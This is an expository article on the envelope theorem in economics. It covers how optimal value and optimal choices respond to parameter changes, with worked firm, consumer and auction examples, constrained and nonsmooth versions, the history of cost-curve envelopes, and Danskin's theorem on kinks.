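# Envelope theorem arguments and the sensitivity of optimal choices to small changes in utility

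## Utility, value and optimal choice when a parameter moves

The envelope theorem gives the rate at which the best result a chooser can attain changes as circumstances outside the chooser's control change. For a firm deciding how much to produce at the going market price, it gives the rate at which maximum profit changes with that price. Economists use the theorem in the theory of consumers and firms, in mechanism design (the design of rules such as those of an auction) and in the study of decisions over time. Sinander (2019), in *The converse envelope theorem*, traces its entry into economics to work by Harold Hotelling in 1932, René Roy in 1947 and Ronald Shephard in 1953, and credits Paul Samuelson with the first systematic treatment, also in 1947. The early versions required options that vary smoothly. Milgrom and Segal (2002), in *Envelope Theorems for Arbitrary Choice Sets*, showed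 that the same formula holds for any set of options, at every point where the best attainable result has a derivative.

The envelope theorem is often summarized as the claim that one can ignore the chooser's own adjustment when the change in circumstances is small. This is easily confused with the claim that the adjustment itself must be small, which can be false. Distinguishing the two claims requires some notation.

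Write x for the choice and θ for the parameter, the feature of the situation that the chooser cannot control. The choice may be one number, such as a firm's output, or a list of numbers, such as a basket of goods. Utility u(x, θ) is whatever the chooser maximises: for a firm it is profit, in money. The feasible set contains the options open to the chooser, and it stays fixed as θ moves unless an example specifies otherwise. The value function V(θ) is the highest utility attainable when the parameter is θ:

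V(θ) = the maximum of u(x, θ) over all feasible x.

An optimal choice x\*(θ) is a choice that attains this maximum, so V(θ) = u(x\*(θ), θ). Osborne's *The envelope theorem* uses different letters for x\*(θ) and V(θ). Several choices may tie for best, and X\*(θ) denotes the set of all of them. In Osborne's extreme case, utility equals θ whatever x is, so every choice is optimal and V(θ) = θ. A problem may also have no optimal choice, as when utility is x and nothing limits x. The problems considered here all have at least one.

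### Three questions about a small change

Suppose the parameter moves from θ to a nearby θ′. One can ask how much the best attainable utility changes, which is V(θ′) − V(θ). One can ask how far the optimal choice moves, which is the distance between x\*(θ) and x\*(θ′). And one can ask what the chooser loses by not reacting at all. The choice that was optimal before the change is the stale choice, and the stale-choice loss is

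V(θ′) − u(x\*(θ), θ′),

the best utility now available minus what the old choice now yields. It is never negative, because V(θ′) is a maximum.

The envelope theorem directly gives only the rate of change of V. In symbols,

V′(θ) = ∂u/∂θ, evaluated at x = x\*(θ).

The right-hand side is the derivative of utility with respect to the parameter, with the choice held fixed at its optimal level. In the price-taking firm example from University of Arizona's *The Envelope Theorem*, when the price rises by a small amount, the firm earns that amount more on each unit it already sells. The firm also changes its output, but this response drops out of the derivative because, at the best output, an extra unit adds about as much to cost as to revenue, so a slight change in output barely affects profit.

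That reasoning does not limit how large the response is. Parametric optimisation, the branch of mathematics that studies how solutions depend on parameters, treats value and choice separately. In *Lectures on Parametric Optimization*, Still (2018) asks whether each changes continuously and whether each has a derivative. He offers the rule of thumb that the value function may be smoother than the optimal choice. Osborne gives an example with u = −(x − |θ|)², where |θ| is the absolute value of θ. The best choice is x = |θ|, which has a sharp corner at θ = 0, while the value is zero for every θ and so has a derivative everywhere.

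Still also asks how the feasible set changes. One of his examples, rewritten as a maximisation, has utility −(x₁ − t)² − (x₂ − 2)² and requires x₁ ≤ 1 and x₂ ≤ 2t, so the second constraint moves with the parameter t. As t rises, the optimal choice follows the points (t, 2t) until t reaches 1, then stays at (1, 2). The value function has no corner at t = 1, because its slope is zero on both sides. When a constraint moves, the envelope formula needs an additional term for the value of relaxing it, so it matters whether the feasible set is fixed.

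### A worked example

Take the price-taking firm and give it a simple cost. Its output is x ≥ 0, the price is θ > 0, and producing x units costs (μ/2)x², where μ is a positive constant. Its profit is

u(x, θ) = θx − (μ/2)x².

The slope of profit u in x is θ − μx. Setting it to zero gives the optimal output, x\*(θ) = θ/μ. Substituting that output into profit gives the value, V(θ) = θ²/μ − θ²/(2μ) = θ²/(2μ). The derivative of u in θ is x, which equals θ/μ at the optimum. This is also the derivative of V in θ, as the envelope formula states.

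Now let μ = 2, so that u = θx − x², and let the price θ rise from 1 to 1.1. The optimal output rises from 0.5 to 0.55, and maximum profit rises from 0.25 to 0.3025, a gain of 0.0525. The envelope estimate of the gain is the slope of V at the old price times the change in price, 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.05. A firm that keeps output at 0.5 earns 1.1 × 0.5 − 0.25 = 0.30, which is 0.0025 below the maximum. This shortfall is less than one per cent of maximum profit, although the optimal output has risen by ten per cent.

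The envelope estimate falls short of the true gain by 0.0025, exactly the stale-choice loss, and a rearrangement shows why. For any utility function, the change in value splits into two parts:

V(θ′) − V(θ) = [u(x\*(θ), θ′) − u(x\*(θ), θ)] + [V(θ′) − u(x\*(θ), θ′)].

The first bracket is the chooser's gain if they keep their old choice, and the second is the stale-choice loss, the utility they give up by not switching to the new optimum. In this example, profit is linear in price at any given output, so the first bracket equals the envelope estimate. Where utility curves in θ, that curvature adds a further error to the estimate.

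For the loss in general, complete the square:

θx − (μ/2)x² = θ²/(2μ) − (μ/2)(x − θ/μ)².

Profit is the maximum profit minus μ/2 times the squared distance from the optimal output. When the price changes by Δθ, the optimal output moves by Δθ/μ, so a firm that keeps its old optimal output earns (μ/2)(Δθ/μ)² = (Δθ)²/(2μ) less than the new maximum profit. With Δθ = 0.1 and μ = 2, the loss is 0.01/4 = 0.0025.

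| Rise in price | Move in output | Gain in maximum profit | Envelope estimate | Stale-choice loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.005 | 0.005025 | 0.005 | 0.000025 |
| 0.1 | 0.05 | 0.0525 | 0.05 | 0.0025 |
| 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.11 | 0.1 | 0.01 |

A quantity is first order in a small change when it is roughly proportional to the change, and second order when it is roughly proportional to the square of the change. If the price increase is ten times smaller, output moves a tenth as far and the loss is a hundredth as large, so the move in output is first order and the loss is second order.

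The example also explains the theorem's name. For each fixed output, the firm's profit plotted against the price is a straight line, and the graph of V is the upper envelope of these lines, touching each one once. The line for an output of 0.5 touches V at a price of 1. At a price of 1.1, the line is at 0.30 and V is at 0.3025, and the difference is the stale-choice loss. This picture requires the parameter to be on the horizontal axis. The University of Arizona's notes instead plot utility against the choice, with one curve for each value of the parameter. In that plot, the value function follows the peaks of the curves and is generally not their envelope.

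How much the firm changes its output depends on μ, which cannot be inferred from the slope of V at the old price alone. A second firm with costs of 0.99x + 0.01x² also produces 0.5 at a price of 1, so its maximum profit also rises at a rate of 0.5 per unit of price, but its μ is only 0.02. When the price reaches 1.1, its best output is 5.5, and keeping output at 0.5 would forgo 0.25 of profit, compared with 0.0025 for the first firm. The envelope estimate of its gain is still 0.05, but the true gain is 0.30.

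### Measuring utility functions and the gaps between them

To go beyond parabolas one needs a way to state how sharply a utility function bends, and how far apart two utility functions are.

When x is a single number, the slope of utility in x is an ordinary derivative. The gradient replaces the derivative when x is a list of numbers, and it lists the slope in each component of x with the others held fixed. For example, the gradient of 3x₁ + x₂ − x₁² is (3 − 2x₁, 1). At a smooth maximum away from the edges of the feasible set, every entry of the gradient is zero.

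A function is Lipschitz with constant L if its output changes by at most L times the change in its input. The firm's optimal output θ/μ is Lipschitz in the price θ with constant 1/μ, which is 0.5 when μ = 2. The function x² has no Lipschitz constant over all numbers, because it becomes steeper without limit, but between 0 and 1 it has the constant 2. The condition can apply to a gradient as well as to a utility level. Davenport and Romberg (2026), in *Convergence of gradient descent*, use a Lipschitz gradient to limit how fast a function's slope can change. The firm's profit has a Lipschitz gradient with constant μ, because its slope θ − μx changes by μ for each unit of x.

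A function is concave if a straight line between two points of its graph never rises above the graph. It is strongly concave with constant μ > 0 if it curves downward everywhere at least as fast as a parabola with second derivative −μ. If the function has a second derivative, that derivative must be −μ or lower at every point, and if x is a list of choices, this must hold in every direction. *Minima of Convex Functions; Algorithmic Setup* (Chen, 2025) gives a version for minimisation that needs no derivatives. The equivalent for maximisation requires that the function remain concave after one adds (μ/2) times the squared length of x to it. The firm's profit θx − x² is strongly concave with μ = 2, since adding x² leaves the straight line θx, which is only just concave.

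A function with a single peak need not be strongly concave. The function −x⁴ is concave and has its only maximum at zero, but its second derivative there is zero, so no positive μ satisfies the condition. Davenport and Romberg make the same distinction for functions to be minimised, where strict convexity does not guarantee strong convexity.

Strong concavity rules out ties, so X\*(θ) contains at most one choice. It also implies that a choice at distance d from the maximum has utility lower by at least (μ/2)d², as Mallik (2026) proves in *Quotient EM under Misspecification*, a paper on statistical estimation. For the firm, μ = 2, so at an output 0.05 away from the best one, utility falls by at least 0.0025, and the completed square shows that it falls by exactly that amount. When curvature varies, the loss can exceed the bound. For example, the function −x² − x⁴ has μ = 2 because its curvature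 is smallest at zero, where it equals 2 in magnitude. At a distance of 1, the function has fallen by 2, while the bound is only 1.

The distance between two utility functions, such as the old one and the new one, can be measured in levels or in slopes. The maximum distance δ is the largest difference between their levels over all feasible choices, and the gradient distance κ is the largest difference between their slopes in x. Two functions can be close by one measure and far apart by the other. Adding a bonus of 5 to utility regardless of the choice gives δ = 5 and κ = 0, and does not change the optimal choice. Adding a fine ripple, 0.001 × sin(1000x), gives a δ of at most 0.001, while the slopes differ by as much as 1.

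The price rise in the running example adds 0.1x to the firm's profit. Adding a small linear term in x like this is called a tilt. The slope of the added term is 0.1 everywhere, so κ = 0.1. The difference in levels grows with x, so δ is infinite if output has no upper limit, and 0.1 if the firm can produce at most one unit. The firm's optimal output moves from 0.5 to 0.55, a distance of 0.05, which equals κ/μ = 0.1/2. For every differentiable, strongly concave utility function on a convex feasible set (one that contains the straight line between any two of its points), the optimal choice moves by at most κ/μ. Mallik uses a tilted parabola to show that no general bound in terms of κ and μ alone can be smaller, since the maximum in his example moves by exactly κ/μ.

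## The envelope theorem for smooth problems

The classical version of the theorem covers a chooser with smooth utility and no binding limit on the choice. Suppose that u(x, θ) has continuous derivatives in x and in θ, that the best choice lies away from the edges of the feasible set, and that x\*(θ) itself has a derivative. Then V has a derivative as well, and

V′(θ) = ∂u/∂θ, at x = x\*(θ).

The proof starts from the definition V(θ) = u(x\*(θ), θ). The parameter enters this expression twice, through the choice and on its own, and the chain rule of calculus adds up the two contributions:

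V′(θ) = (∂u/∂x) × x\*′(θ) + ∂u/∂θ.

Sinander calls the product (∂u/∂x) × x\*′(θ) the indirect effect, since it comes from the change in the choice, and calls ∂u/∂θ the direct effect. At a smooth maximum ∂u/∂x is zero (the first-order condition), so the indirect effect is zero whatever the size of x\*′(θ), and only the direct effect remains. If x is a list of choices, the indirect effect is a sum with one product for each entry, and the first-order condition makes every product zero.

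The indirect effect of a price change is zero when a firm starts from its optimum, however strongly its output responds. The price-taking firm with profit θx − x² gains 0.5 in profit per unit of price at a price of 1, all from the direct effect. A badly run firm with the same costs might produce 0.3 at this price and raise output one for one as the price rises. The slope of its profit in output is 1 − 0.6 = 0.4, so its profit rises at a rate of 0.3 + 0.4 × 1 = 0.7, and more than half of that comes from the change in output. The firm with the much flatter marginal cost, whose costs are 0.99x + 0.01x², raises output by 50 units per unit of price, but its indirect effect is 0 × 50 = 0 because it starts from its optimum.

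### Why the value function is an envelope

In geometry, the envelope of a family of curves is a curve that is tangent to every member of the family, and to some member at each of its own points. Border, in *Classical Envelope Theorem*, shows the link to maximisation with the utility function u = θ − (x − θ)² + 1, where x and θ both lie between 0 and 2. The best choice is x = θ, so V(θ) = θ + 1. Border pictures utility as a surface above the plane of x and θ, seen from the side with the x-axis pointing away from the viewer. V is the skyline of this surface, and each fixed choice of x gives a slice through it. The slices are parabolas in θ, whereas in the firm's case they were straight lines. The slice for x = 1 touches the skyline at θ = 1, where both have height 2 and slope 1. At θ = 1.5, the slice has height 2.25 and the skyline has height 2.5.

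The slopes must agree because V never lies below a slice. The gap V(θ) − u(1, θ) is zero at θ = 1 and positive or zero everywhere else, so it has a minimum there, and the derivative of a smooth function at an interior minimum is zero. Drandakis (1999), in *The Envelope Theorem in Its Proper Perspective*, points out that this argument also applies when the choice varies with θ. Any smooth rule for choosing x that coincides with the optimal choice at one value of θ yields a utility tangent to V at that value, however unreasonable the rule is elsewhere. In Border's example, the rule x = 3θ − 2 is optimal at θ = 1 but moves three times as fast as the optimal choice. At θ = 1.1 it yields a utility of 2.06, compared with 2.09 from keeping x = 1 and a maximum of 2.1. Both shortfalls are second order. Every smooth response has the same first-order effect on utility at the optimum, so the envelope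 formula is no reason to favor leaving the choice unchanged.

The same comparison yields a fact about curvature. Since the gap has a minimum where V and a slice touch, V must curve upward at least as much as the slice does. Differentiating the envelope formula once more, for a single choice variable, gives the difference between the two curvatures:

V″(θ) − ∂²u/∂θ² = (∂²u/∂x∂θ) × x\*′(θ) ≥ 0.

The optimal x rises with the parameter when a higher parameter value raises the marginal utility of x, and falls when it lowers it. For the firm, a higher price makes each extra unit more profitable, so output cannot fall. This argument gives the direction of the response but not its size.

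Plotting the curves against the choice x also produces an envelope, but it is the value function of the reverse problem, in which someone picks the best θ for a given x. In Border's example this envelope is x + 1.25, and the University of Arizona's notes explain the point with a nearly identical function. If θ is a firm's capital and x its output, V gives the highest profit for a given amount of capital, and the other envelope gives the highest profit for a given output.

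### Constraints and the value of relaxing them

Most economic choices run up against a limit, such as a budget. Write the limit as g(x, θ) ≥ 0 and suppose that it binds, so that g = 0 at the best choice for every θ nearby. Utility may still be rising in x at that point, but only in directions that would break the constraint. The first-order condition changes accordingly. For some number λ ≥ 0, the Lagrange multiplier,

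∂u/∂x + λ × ∂g/∂x = 0.

The left-hand side is the derivative with respect to x of the Lagrangian L = u + λg, which adds the constraint to utility with weight λ.

The proof in the University of Arizona's notes has three steps. The chain rule again gives V′ = (∂u/∂x) × x\*′ + ∂u/∂θ. The new first-order condition allows −λ × ∂g/∂x to replace ∂u/∂x. Finally, g(x\*(θ), θ) stays at zero as θ moves, so its own derivative is zero, which means that (∂g/∂x) × x\*′ = −∂g/∂θ. Putting these together,

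V′(θ) = ∂u/∂θ + λ × ∂g/∂θ.

The right-hand side is the derivative of the Lagrangian with respect to θ, with x and λ held fixed. If the parameter is the available amount b in a constraint function g = b − c(x), then ∂u/∂b = 0 and ∂g/∂b = 1, so V′(b) = λ. The multiplier is the rate at which the maximum attainable utility rises as the constraint loosens, which economists call the constraint's shadow value.

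Suppose a consumer has utility x₁x₂ from two goods, with prices p₁ = 2 and p₂ = 5 and a budget m = 40. Here g = m − p₁x₁ − p₂x₂. The first-order conditions are x₂ = λp₁ and x₁ = λp₂, so the consumer spends half the budget on each good. The best basket is 10 units of good one and 4 of good two, which gives V = 40 and λ = 4/2 = 2. In general, V = m²/(4p₁p₂).

One more unit of budget should add about λ = 2 to utility, and the true gain is 2.025. The price p₁ does not appear in the utility function, so the formula without the constraint term would give no change in utility when p₁ rises from 2 to 2.1. With that term, the rate of change is −λx₁ = −20, so the estimated loss is 2. The actual loss is 1.905, which leaves utility at 38.095. The loss is about 2 because the old basket now costs 41, which is 1 more than the consumer has, and each unit of budget adds about 2 to utility.

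The consumer can no longer afford the old basket, so the loss from keeping it is undefined unless we restore that option. Suppose the consumer receives the one extra unit of budget needed to buy it. The old basket still yields a utility of 40, and the best basket at the new price yields 40.024. The gain from adjusting, 0.024, is again small compared with the loss of 2 from the tighter budget.

Where the constraint does not bind, λ is zero and the formula reduces to the unconstrained one. The formula also requires a multiplier to exist, and sometimes none does. For example, if the chooser maximises x subject to x² ≤ θ, with θ positive, the best choice is √θ, and V′ and λ both equal 1/(2√θ), which grows without limit as θ falls to zero. At θ = 0 the only feasible choice is x = 0, where the constraint's slope is zero, so no value of λ satisfies the first-order condition. Textbook theorems exclude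 such cases by requiring the gradients of the binding constraints to be linearly independent, meaning that none of them is zero or a weighted sum of the others.

Border's proof of the constrained theorem differentiates the multiplier as well as the choice, so it must assume that both are smooth in θ. He left the version without smooth multipliers as a conjecture, with what he called "an uncomfortable gap" in the proof. The derivation above avoids this assumption because it never differentiates λ. *Envelope Theorems for Static Optimization and Calculus of Variations* (Blot and Yilmaz, 2021) also does without smooth multipliers, in a much more general setting with many constraints and infinitely many dimensions.

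### From cost curves to a general theorem

Economists used envelopes before they had the theorem. Nakano's (中野) *包絡線定理と費用曲線の経済学史的展開*, a Japanese-language history of the theorem and cost curves, goes back to 1889, when Rudolf Auspitz and Richard Lieben in Vienna built supply and demand curves as envelopes. Francis Edgeworth noticed the technique in a review that year and used it in 1890 to criticise Alfred Marshall's downward-sloping supply curves. Later economists largely overlooked this episode until Schmidt (2004) examined it in detail in *Really Pushing the Envelope*.

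The idea reappeared in the early 1930s in a puzzle about factories. In the short run a firm's plant has a fixed size, and in the long run the firm can pick the best size for its output. Jacob Viner wanted a drawing in which the long-run average cost curve never rose above any short-run curve but passed through the lowest point of each. His draughtsman, a mathematician named Wong, refused on mathematical grounds. In the published figure, short-run curves therefore dip below the long-run one, which is impossible if the firm can always pick its best plant. Roy Harrod drew the curves correctly at about the same time.

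A small example shows why Wong was right. Let a plant of size k cost 3 + k, and let producing q units in it cost a further q²/k. The best size for an output of q is k = q, so long-run average cost is 3/q + 2, which falls as output grows. A plant of size 1 has average cost 4/q + q, which is lowest at an output of 2, where it equals 4. But a plant of size 2 makes 2 units at an average cost of 3.5. The plant of size 1 is best only at an output of 1, where its average cost curve touches the long-run curve and both fall at a rate of 3. The two curves must have equal slopes where they touch, so a sloping long-run curve cannot touch a short-run curve at its minimum.

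Hotelling's lemma, Shephard's lemma and Roy's identity each apply the envelope formula to a price. By Hotelling's lemma, the derivative of a firm's maximum profit with respect to the price of an input is minus the amount of the input it buys. By Shephard's lemma, the derivative of the minimum cost of a given output with respect to an input price is the amount of that input the firm uses. Roy's identity gives a consumer's demand for a good as minus the derivative of the value function with respect to the good's price, divided by the derivative of the value function with respect to the budget. In the example above, this is 20/2 = 10, the quantity of good one in the basket.

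Samuelson's *Foundations of Economic Analysis* (1947) turned the separate results into a general method. In his Nobel lecture, *Maximum Principles in Analytical Economics* (1970), Samuelson credited Hotelling's 1932 work as a stimulus and gave an example of what maximisation implies. If a higher price for fertiliser leads a firm to buy more caviar, then a higher price for caviar must lead it to buy more fertiliser. This holds because both effects are the negative of the same second derivative of maximum profit, taken with respect to the two prices in either order.

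Samuelson also derived an economic version of Le Chatelier's principle, a result in thermodynamics. When the wage rises, a firm cuts its labour at least as much in the long run, when it can also adjust its land, as in the short run, when its land is fixed. The long-run profit function touches the short-run one at the old wage and curves upward at least as much there. The slope of each function is minus the labour hired, so long-run labour falls at least as fast.

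In 1966 and 1967, Danskin found the one-sided derivatives of a maximum when several choices tie. Eugene Silberberg recast the theorem in 1974 as the minimisation of V(θ) − u(x, θ) over x and θ together. Others trace this idea to the economist W. M. Gorman. Lawrence Benveniste and José Scheinkman proved an envelope theorem for decisions over time in 1979.

### What the textbook proof assumes

The chain-rule proof uses the fact that ∂u/∂x is zero, which is true at a minimum as well as at a maximum. Let u = θx − x³/3, with x between −1.5 and 1.5 and θ near 1. The slope in x is θ − x², which is zero at the best choice, √θ, and at the worst, −√θ. Someone who always picks the worst gets −(2/3)θ^(3/2), whose derivative is −√θ. This equals ∂u/∂θ = x at x = −√θ, so the envelope formula also holds for the worst choice.

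Sinander gives an even simpler example, in which utility is xθ and both x and θ lie between 0 and 1. Choosing x = 1 at every θ is optimal and choosing x = 0 at every θ is as bad as possible, yet the formula holds for both. Although ∂u/∂x = θ is positive whenever θ > 0, the indirect effect is zero because the choice does not vary with θ. Sinander's classical converse shows that a choice rule that is Lipschitz in θ satisfies the formula exactly when, at almost every θ, the chooser cannot gain to first order by switching to what the rule prescribes at a nearby θ. A rule can therefore satisfy the formula even when a choice it never prescribes would be better.

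The assumption that x\*(θ) has a derivative is a more serious difficulty for anyone interested in how choices respond. Hosoya (2025), in *Clarke Differentials and the Envelope Theorem in Dynamic Programming*, notes that the usual proof depends heavily on it. If x\* has a derivative at θ, a small enough change in θ moves the choice by an amount at most roughly proportional to the change. The choice therefore cannot jump at θ, and the ratio of its move to the change in θ cannot grow without limit as the change shrinks. That ratio can still be large, as it is for the firm with the much flatter costs. An argument that cites the classical theorem as evidence that the best choice does not jump therefore assumes its conclusion, and it doesn't limit the size of the response either.

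Textbooks can justify the assumption, but only with facts about utility that the envelope formula does not contain. Drandakis assumes a unique optimal choice away from the edges, a utility function with continuous second derivatives, and strict downward curvature at the optimum. The implicit function theorem then makes x\* differentiable. For a single choice variable, one differentiates the first-order condition ∂u/∂x = 0 along the optimal path and solves for the response:

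x\*′(θ) = −(∂²u/∂x∂θ) / (∂²u/∂x²).

For the firm this gives 1/μ again. The denominator is the curvature of utility with respect to the choice. Any limit on how far the choice moves comes from this curvature, and the formula is undefined where the curvature is zero.

The envelope theorem for the value function also holds under weaker assumptions about the optimal choice. Border states an unconstrained version in which x\* need only be continuous, so the choice may move very fast but may not jump. Blot and Yilmaz require only that the choice have a rate of change in each direction from the starting parameter, which allows corners in its path. Still's example with the moving constraint has such a corner, and the Lagrangian formula gives the correct slope of V there, although the textbook proof does not apply. Blot and Yilmaz also assume that an optimal choice exists at every nearby parameter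 value, whereas work in perturbation theory tries to prove this.

Even requiring x\* to be continuous excludes important cases. Sinander gives the example of a revenue-maximising auction, in which a bidder's chance of winning can jump as their valuation rises past a threshold. Milgrom and Segal removed the need for any such condition on the choice with a proof that compares utilities at neighbouring parameter values and never differentiates x\*.

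## The envelope theorem for arbitrary choice sets, and where the value has a kink

Suppose the price-taking firm can produce only whole units, and x units cost x²/2. At a price of 1, one unit earns a profit of 0.5, while producing nothing or two units earns 0. The chain-rule proof doesn't apply, because it uses the slope of profit in x, which doesn't exist when output can only change in whole units. The envelope formula still holds. One unit is the best output at every price θ between 0.5 and 1.5, so maximum profit there is θ − 0.5, and its slope is 1, the number of units sold.

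Milgrom and Segal proved an envelope theorem that puts no structure on the feasible set. The options can be numbers, contracts or job offers, and the theorem needs no notion of one option being close to another. Let x\* be any optimal choice at θ, and suppose that u(x\*, θ) is differentiable in θ at that point. If the value function V is also differentiable at θ, then V′(θ) = ∂u/∂θ, evaluated at x\*.

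For the proof, hold x\* fixed while the parameter moves to θ′. The choice x\* is still feasible, so V(θ′) ≥ u(x\*, θ′), and at the starting point V(θ) = u(x\*, θ). Subtracting gives

V(θ′) − V(θ) ≥ u(x\*, θ′) − u(x\*, θ).

If θ′ is above θ, divide both sides by the positive number θ′ − θ and let θ′ fall towards θ. The right-hand slope of V is then at least ∂u/∂θ. If θ′ is below θ, the divisor is negative and the inequality reverses, so the left-hand slope of V is at most ∂u/∂θ. Together,

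left-hand slope of V ≤ ∂u/∂θ at x\* ≤ right-hand slope of V.

When V has a derivative, its two one-sided slopes are equal, and the partial derivative trapped between them must equal them both.

The proof works for any optimal choice, so if several choices are optimal at a point where V is differentiable, they must all have the same ∂u/∂θ there.

At this level of generality, the theorem requires a condition on V itself, which is harder to check than a condition on u. Oyama (2024), in the lecture slides *Envelope Theorem*, calls the differentiability of V the real content of the theorem, since the formula follows in a few lines once V has a derivative.

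### Recovering the value from its slopes

Often V only needs to have a derivative at almost every θ, meaning everywhere except on a set of total length zero. A bound on how fast V can change guarantees this.

Let δ be the maximum distance between the utility functions at θ and at θ′. For every feasible x,

u(x, θ′) ≤ u(x, θ) + δ ≤ V(θ) + δ.

Let V(θ) be the highest utility available at θ. If moving from θ to θ′ changes each option's utility by at most δ, and x is the best choice at θ′, then V(θ′) = u(x, θ′) ≤ u(x, θ) + δ ≤ V(θ) + δ. The same argument with θ and θ′ swapped gives V(θ) ≤ V(θ′) + δ, so V changes by at most δ. If ∂u/∂θ lies between −B and B for every choice and parameter value, each option's utility changes by at most B times the change in θ, so V is Lipschitz in θ with constant B. For example, if θ is the price facing a firm that can produce at most one unit, ∂u/∂θ is the firm's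 output, so B = 1 and its maximum profit never changes by more than the price does.

A Lipschitz function of one number has a derivative almost everywhere and equals the integral of that derivative. Milgrom and Segal's first theorem identifies the derivative, which gives their integral formula:

V(θ′) − V(θ) = ∫ ∂u/∂θ (x\*(s), s) ds, with s running from θ to θ′.

The integrand at each s is evaluated at a choice that is optimal at s, and if several choices are optimal, any of them can be used. For the firm with profit θx − x², the optimal output at price s is s/2. Integrating s/2 from 1 to 1.1 gives 0.0525, the exact gain in maximum profit.

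Milgrom and Segal replace the constant B with a single function b(θ) that has a finite integral and satisfies |∂u/∂θ| ≤ b(θ) for every choice and almost every θ. They also require u to be absolutely continuous in θ for each choice, meaning that its change between any two parameter values is the integral of its derivative. Yu's short proof in *The Differentiability of the Upper Envelop* (2012) bounds the change in V by the integral of b between the two parameter values, which takes the place of B times the distance in the earlier argument. For the formula itself, u must also be differentiable in θ for every choice, and an optimal choice must exist at almost every θ.

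Without the function b, the formula can fail badly. Let x be any number above 0 and up to 1, let θ lie between 0 and 1, and let

u(x, θ) = 2θx/(θ² + x²).

For each fixed x > 0, the utility u(x, θ) = 2θx/(θ² + x²) is a smooth function of θ. At θ = 0 every choice yields 0, so V(0) = 0. At any θ > 0 the choice x = θ yields 1, which is the maximum because 2θx never exceeds θ² + x². V therefore jumps from 0 to 1 as θ leaves zero. Since ∂u/∂θ is zero along the optimal choice, its integral is also zero and does not account for the jump. The smallest function b(θ) that bounds |∂u/∂θ| over all choices is 1/(2θ), whose integral down to zero is infinite, so no integrable bound exists.

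Auction theory often uses the integral formula. Suppose two bidders each privately value an object at some θ, drawn uniformly between 0 and 1. A bidder's utility is θ times the chance of winning, minus the expected payment. Its derivative in θ, at a fixed bid, is the chance of winning. If the bidder with the higher value always wins, that chance is θ. If a bidder with a value of zero also has an expected utility of zero, the formula gives V(θ) = θ²/2. The expected payment is then θ² − θ²/2 = θ²/2 under every payment rule that meets these two conditions. When the winner pays their own bid, the equilibrium bid is θ/2, paid with probability θ. When the winner pays the loser's bid, bidding one's true value is optimal, and the expected payment is again θ²/2. This is a case of the revenue equivalence theorem, which Roger Myerson proved in 1981.

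If the seller now refuses bids below 0.5, a bidder's chance of winning is zero for values below 0.5 and jumps to 0.5 at that value. The formula still holds, with V equal to zero up to 0.5 and (θ² − 0.25)/2 above it. V is continuous but has a kink at θ = 0.5, where its slope is 0 on the left and 0.5 on the right.

### Danskin's theorem

A bidder who values the object at exactly 0.5 is indifferent between staying out and bidding the minimum. Both choices are optimal, but they give different chances of winning, so the payoff has a different partial derivative in θ at each choice, and V has a kink at θ = 0.5.

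A simple example of a kink is u = θx with x between −1 and 1. The best choice is 1 when θ is positive and −1 when it is negative, so V(θ) = |θ|. At θ = 0 every choice yields zero, so the set of optimal choices X\*(0) is the whole interval. The partial derivative ∂u/∂θ equals x, so its smallest and largest values over X\*(0) are −1 and 1, which are the left and right slopes of V at θ = 0.

Danskin proved that this pattern is general. His theorem requires a compact feasible set. For numbers and lists of numbers, this means that the set is bounded and contains its own edges. It also requires u and ∂u/∂θ to be continuous in x and θ jointly. Then V has a slope on each side of every θ:

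right-hand slope of V = the largest ∂u/∂θ over X\*(θ),

left-hand slope of V = the smallest ∂u/∂θ over X\*(θ).

If θ is a list of parameters, the same result holds for movement in any direction, with the rate of change of u in that direction in place of ∂u/∂θ. Danskin, a US Navy researcher, used the result in military allocation problems, according to Katzourakis (2026) in *Semi-differentiability of generalised $L^\infty$ envelopes with applications to supremal functionals*.

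The comparison in Milgrom and Segal's proof already gives half of the theorem, since the right-hand slope is at least ∂u/∂θ for every optimal choice. For the other half, let θ′ fall towards θ and let x′ be optimal at θ′. Since x′ can do no better than V(θ) at the old parameter,

V(θ′) − V(θ) ≤ u(x′, θ′) − u(x′, θ).

Dividing the right-hand side by θ′ − θ gives ∂u/∂θ at x′ and some parameter value between θ and θ′. Because the feasible set is compact, there is a sequence of values θ′ approaching θ along which the choices x′ converge to some feasible x̄. Because u is continuous, x̄ is optimal at θ. Because ∂u/∂θ is continuous, the bound converges to ∂u/∂θ at x̄, which is at most its maximum over X\*(θ). The proof uses each hypothesis once, so it is easy to see what goes wrong when one fails.

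Under Danskin's conditions, then, V has a derivative at θ exactly when all the optimal choices have the same ∂u/∂θ. Kinks do not require sharp edges in the feasible set or in utility. Oyama's example is a polynomial, smooth in both x and θ:

u = −x⁴/4 − θx³/3 + x²/2 + θx − 1/4, with θ between −1 and 1.

As a function of x, the objective has peaks at −1 and 1, with a valley between them at −θ. The peaks have heights −2θ/3 and 2θ/3, so V = (2/3)|θ|, which has a kink at θ = 0, where the heights are equal.

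A tie can occur without a kink. Lahiri (2003), in *Envelope Theorems For Finite Choice Sets*, studied problems with finitely many options whose utilities are continuous in θ. If the utilities of the tied options are all differentiable at the tie, V is differentiable there exactly when their derivatives are equal. For example, let option A always yield 0 and option B yield θ³. The best option switches from A to B as θ passes zero, but V has no kink there because both slopes are zero.

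With finitely many options, a small enough change in θ can't make a new option optimal, because every option that was strictly worse remains strictly worse. A unique best option therefore remains the best for nearby θ, and V has a derivative whenever that option's utility does. Lahiri also shows that if the best option is unique at every θ, it must be the same option throughout, so a chooser who switches must face a tie at some θ.

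For a firm facing market prices, ties and kinks do coincide. Profit is the sum of prices times quantities, so its derivatives with respect to prices are the quantities. Two different production plans therefore always have different derivatives. Oyama shows that if the set of feasible plans is closed and convex, maximum profit has a derivative at given prices exactly when there is a unique best plan. Hotelling's lemma therefore applies at exactly those prices. The firm that produces whole units has kinks at prices of 0.5, 1.5, 2.5 and so on, where it is indifferent between two outputs.

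### Which way the kinks point

All of these kinks look like the one in |θ|, with a slope that rises from left to right. *Decomposing Common Agency* (2026) proves that the maximum of any family of smooth functions never has a right-hand slope below its left-hand slope. This follows from the inequality in Milgrom and Segal's proof, which shows that ∂u/∂θ at any optimal choice lies between the two slopes.

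V is also differentiable when it is concave, because the slope of a concave function cannot rise from left to right, whereas the slope of V cannot fall at a kink. Oyama's version requires only that V be concave, that each choice's utility have a derivative in θ, and that an optimal choice exist at every θ. The feasible set need not be compact, and the optimum need not be unique. V is concave whenever the feasible set is convex and u is concave in x and θ together. Economists use this argument for decisions made over time, and Hosoya obtains an envelope formula for such decisions without assuming concavity.

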